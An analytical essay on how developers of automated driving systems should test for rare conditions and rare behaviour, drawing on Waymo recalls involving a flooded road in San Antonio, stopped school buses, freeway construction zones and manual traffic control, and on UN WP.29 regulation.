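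The NTSB did not list darkness among the causes, although it mentioned the night when it described the pedestrian's crossing as unsafe. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber later told investigators that its newer software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). If that is correct, better software could have prevented the crash despite the darkness.

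The evidence points mainly to failures of classification, prediction and supervision. A daytime test with a pedestrian crossing the same road away from a crosswalk might therefore have revealed the weakness in the ADS. Only comparing the same crossing by day and by night could show whether darkness made the weakness worse.

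## Can a developer rule out rare conditions but not rare behaviour?

A robotaxi company can suspend its service before a snowstorm, but it can't stop another driver from running a red light. A developer might conclude that it has to test for rare behaviour but can exclude rare conditions from the operational design domain (ODD).

In the formula for expected failures, excluding snow lowers p(e), the share of driving that takes place in snow, but does not change F, the chance that the system fails if it meets snow anyway. The argument therefore holds only if p(e) falls almost to zero and the developer cannot control p(b|e), the probability of a given behaviour in those conditions. Several Waymo recalls give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

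### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo describes the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away.

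Waymo recalled the fifth and sixth generations of its ADS, which ran on 3,791 vehicles. It described the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. The flooding was a rare condition, but the car had detected it, so the failure was in how the car responded. A test of its cameras and lidar in heavy rain might have found nothing wrong.

A car going 40 mph on a very slippery wet road (friction coefficient 0.3) needs about 72 m to stop if it uses no more than 75% of the available grip. Waymo's form does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, and the field for the cause is blank. There may be some reason for a planner to avoid stopping on a fast road, where a following driver could hit the car.

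On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It told FOX 7 Austin that it was refining its operations in intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio. The form describes these restrictions as "additional", which suggests that Waymo already had some limits, but they had not kept this car off this road.

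The interim remedy changed when and where the cars drive but, as Waymo describes it, not what a car does when it reaches a flooded lane. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

Too much caution also causes problems. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through, witnesses told FOX 7 Austin. A final remedy has to enable the cars to distinguish water they can cross from water they can't. Excluding cars from an area avoids that problem only while the exclusion lasts.

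### When the weather changes during a trip

A company that suspends its service when heavy rain begins still has cars on the road with passengers. Those cars have to drive through the weather the company wanted to exclude, either to finish their trips or to find somewhere safe to stop.

The car also has to detect that it has left its ODD. For snow or fog, this may be fairly easy. A flood is harder, because the danger depends on the depth of the water, which is hard to judge when muddy water hides the road. Rain that fell an hour earlier, several kilometres away, can flood a road under a clear sky, and a rule based on rain on the windscreen would miss this. A map of places that tend to flood would help, but it would not show a flood caused by a drain that blocked that morning.

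Suppose a fleet would drive 1 million km a year in heavy rain and crash ten times. With good forecasts, the developer avoids 90% of that distance, which leaves 100,000 km and one crash. If the developer then puts heavy rain outside the ODD and stops testing for it, later software may get worse in heavy rain without anyone noticing. If the crash rate in heavy rain rises tenfold, the fleet is back to ten crashes a year.

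The storms that remain are the ones forecasters missed, so they are also likely to be unusually sudden and local. A developer that relies on exclusion therefore still needs some tests in the excluded condition, though these can be narrower than tests for a system meant to operate in storms. The car has to recognise the condition in time, avoid making things worse and stop in a suitable place, which in a flood means somewhere that won't soon be under water.

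### Foreseeable and preventable

In 2019, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, known as WP.29, adopted a principle for automated vehicles. Within their operational domain, they should cause no injury or death in a crash that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) treats the two tests as independent, which gives four quadrants:

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
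|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The ADS must avoid the crash | The ADS should reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | Developers should collect such events and improve the system | Society should manage the cost, for example through insurance |

JAMA evaluates only the top left quadrant and leaves the other three to best efforts. It divides that quadrant into normal situations, such as keeping in lane and obeying traffic law, and trigger situations, where a disturbance creates a risk.

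An event can be "foreseeable" even if nobody can predict the particular instance. For example, everybody knows that some drivers will run red lights, even though nobody knows which driver will do it next. A crash with such a driver is therefore foreseeable, and it belongs in the top left quadrant whenever a competent and careful driver could have avoided it.

The flood appears to belong there too. Roads flood in severe weather, and the car detected the water before driving into it. If it had room to stop, the event was preventable. The UN principle concerns injuries and deaths, so it was not breached, because nobody was in the car. But the next car might have had a passenger.

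JAMA's exclusion of flooding from its vehicle-dynamics evaluation makes sense for a test of grip, because no ADS can steer a car that is afloat. But a flood can cover a road before the authorities close it, and the ADS then has to decide, before the car reaches deep water, whether to stop. A perception test would not necessarily cover that decision either, since a car could detect the water correctly and still drive in. A developer that wants to test for the San Antonio failure has to add a scenario in which the car approaches a flooded lane with enough room to stop.

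The phrase "within their operational domain" also leaves unclear how to treat crashes in conditions the developer has excluded. If a developer excludes floods and a car crashes in one, the developer could argue that the crash happened outside the domain. But the car entered the flood on a trip the developer had allowed. It is more reasonable to ask whether leaving the domain was foreseeable and whether the car could have stopped before it left.

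### Excluding places and hours

A developer can't control what other drivers do, but it can choose which drivers its cars meet. A service that runs only on motorways encounters very few traffic signals, so hardly anyone can run a red light in front of its cars. The cars will still meet drivers who cut in sharply and, occasionally, one going the wrong way.

After Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Those hours make up about a third of the day. On 24 November 2025, Topka asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The NTSB is investigating incidents involving Waymo's cars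 and Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, so the cars were still sharing the road with school buses that month.

School buses run to a timetable, so they are easier to avoid than a flash flood. But excluding the hours when they run is a major restriction, because those hours include both rush hours on every school day. The car could also still meet a school bus on a midday trip.

In November 2026, Waymo stopped driving on all US freeways. California had already barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo had reported a similar problem in July. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said a car might drive into a freeway construction zone at speed either because it failed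 to recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

If a developer keeps its cars off the freeway, they avoid the closed lanes and the vans merging at high speed from slip roads. But passengers' trips then move to streets with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Excluding one rare condition can therefore increase the cars' exposure to several kinds of rare behaviour.

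The same week, Waymo filed a recall over junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The table compares Waymo's responses in four recalls.

| Recall | What the car met | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | A stopped bus with flashing lights | Updated the software |
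| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | Water across a fast road | Restricted service by weather and area while it developed a final remedy |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | A lane closed to traffic | Left US freeways while it developed a remedy |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | A person directing traffic | Updated the software |

This pattern partly supports the original argument. Waymo excluded the two road conditions and used new software for the two cases that involved other people's actions. An officer can step into any junction at any hour, so Waymo can't practically exclude that situation. But the Austin request shows that Waymo could have excluded most school buses for a while. The number of trips lost explains the choice at least as well as any difference between conditions and behaviour. Avoiding a few fast roads in a storm loses few trips, while stopping during school hours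 would lose many.

The amount of warning a developer gets also matters. School hours are known months ahead and a snowstorm perhaps a day ahead. A cloudburst may give a few minutes' notice, and a driver running a red light may give a second or two. Exclusion works well when the warning is long and not at all when it is very short, and both conditions and behaviour vary in how much warning they give.

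### A stopped school bus is not rare

The school-bus failures began with a situation that American drivers near schools meet on any school day. A bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and other drivers must wait while children get off.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Georgia. An unsupervised Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off.

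Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The ADS has long had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. Afterwards, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the ADS sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

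Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past it. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it installed new software in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new version no longer prioritises moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Those 12 citations came over about seven weeks, when Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week by NHTSA's figure, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Failures were rare per mile, even though stopped school buses are a common situation. If, hypothetically, a car met one every 1,000 miles, the fleet would have had about 14,000 encounters, with one citation for every 1,200. The true number of failures is probably higher, because a car can illegally pass a bus without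 getting a citation, as happened in the first known case.

Any failure can be called a rare event if it is described narrowly enough, for example as a bus at a certain angle with a second priority vehicle behind it. If engineers had treated these failures as rare events, they would have looked for unusual buses, when the fault was a conflict between two of the system's own rules after a routine update.

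A test that ended once the car had stopped would also have missed the fault, because the cars usually slowed or stopped at first. To find it, testers have to leave the car beside the bus until the lights go off, many times, and do so again after every change to the prediction software. In JAMA's scheme, this situation belongs with the normal ones, because it is a matter of obeying traffic law.

### Did the fix work?

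Some incidents do not fit Waymo's explanation well. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that release can't have caused it. Austin's school district had documented 19 cases by late November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of these cars may have been running the old version, but that can't explain the incidents in January.

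On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. The fix may have been incomplete, or the cars may have had a separate fault around school buses that did not come from the August release.

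Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the period includes the summer holidays and violations can go uncited. The number of stopped buses that the cars met since March, and how many they passed, would be more informative.

In December 2025, Waymo had also told KSAT that its November updates made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, and that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The crash figure covers all driving, so it could be excellent even if the cars had a fault that appeared only beside school buses.

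### What the UN regulation would require

WP.29 adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object by 30 January 2027, the regulation will then count as adopted and take effect. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date.

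According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the draft relies less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its safety case, and the monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The draft does not use a list of tests to decide which storms a vehicle must be able to handle. A manufacturer that excludes flooding would have to defend that choice in its safety case, and the San Antonio event suggests that an authority should ask for evidence of how the car recognises a flood, how long that takes and what the car does next.

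The draft is more specific about other road users, with an annex that lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026, a group called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Experts at the meeting replied that the annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss it further. Listing behaviours makes it harder for a manufacturer to overlook them, but such a list would not have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault, because the buses and children were behaving normally.

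In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards, as the agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. WP.29 has prepared a parallel global technical regulation that can work with self-certification, and NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on a draft to help form the US position.

In-service monitoring is the part of the UN approach that most resembles what happened with the school buses. Waymo found the first known case through its own field monitoring, but it didn't start installing the fix until more than six weeks after the event. During that time its cars drove roughly 12 million miles, and children got off school buses every weekday.
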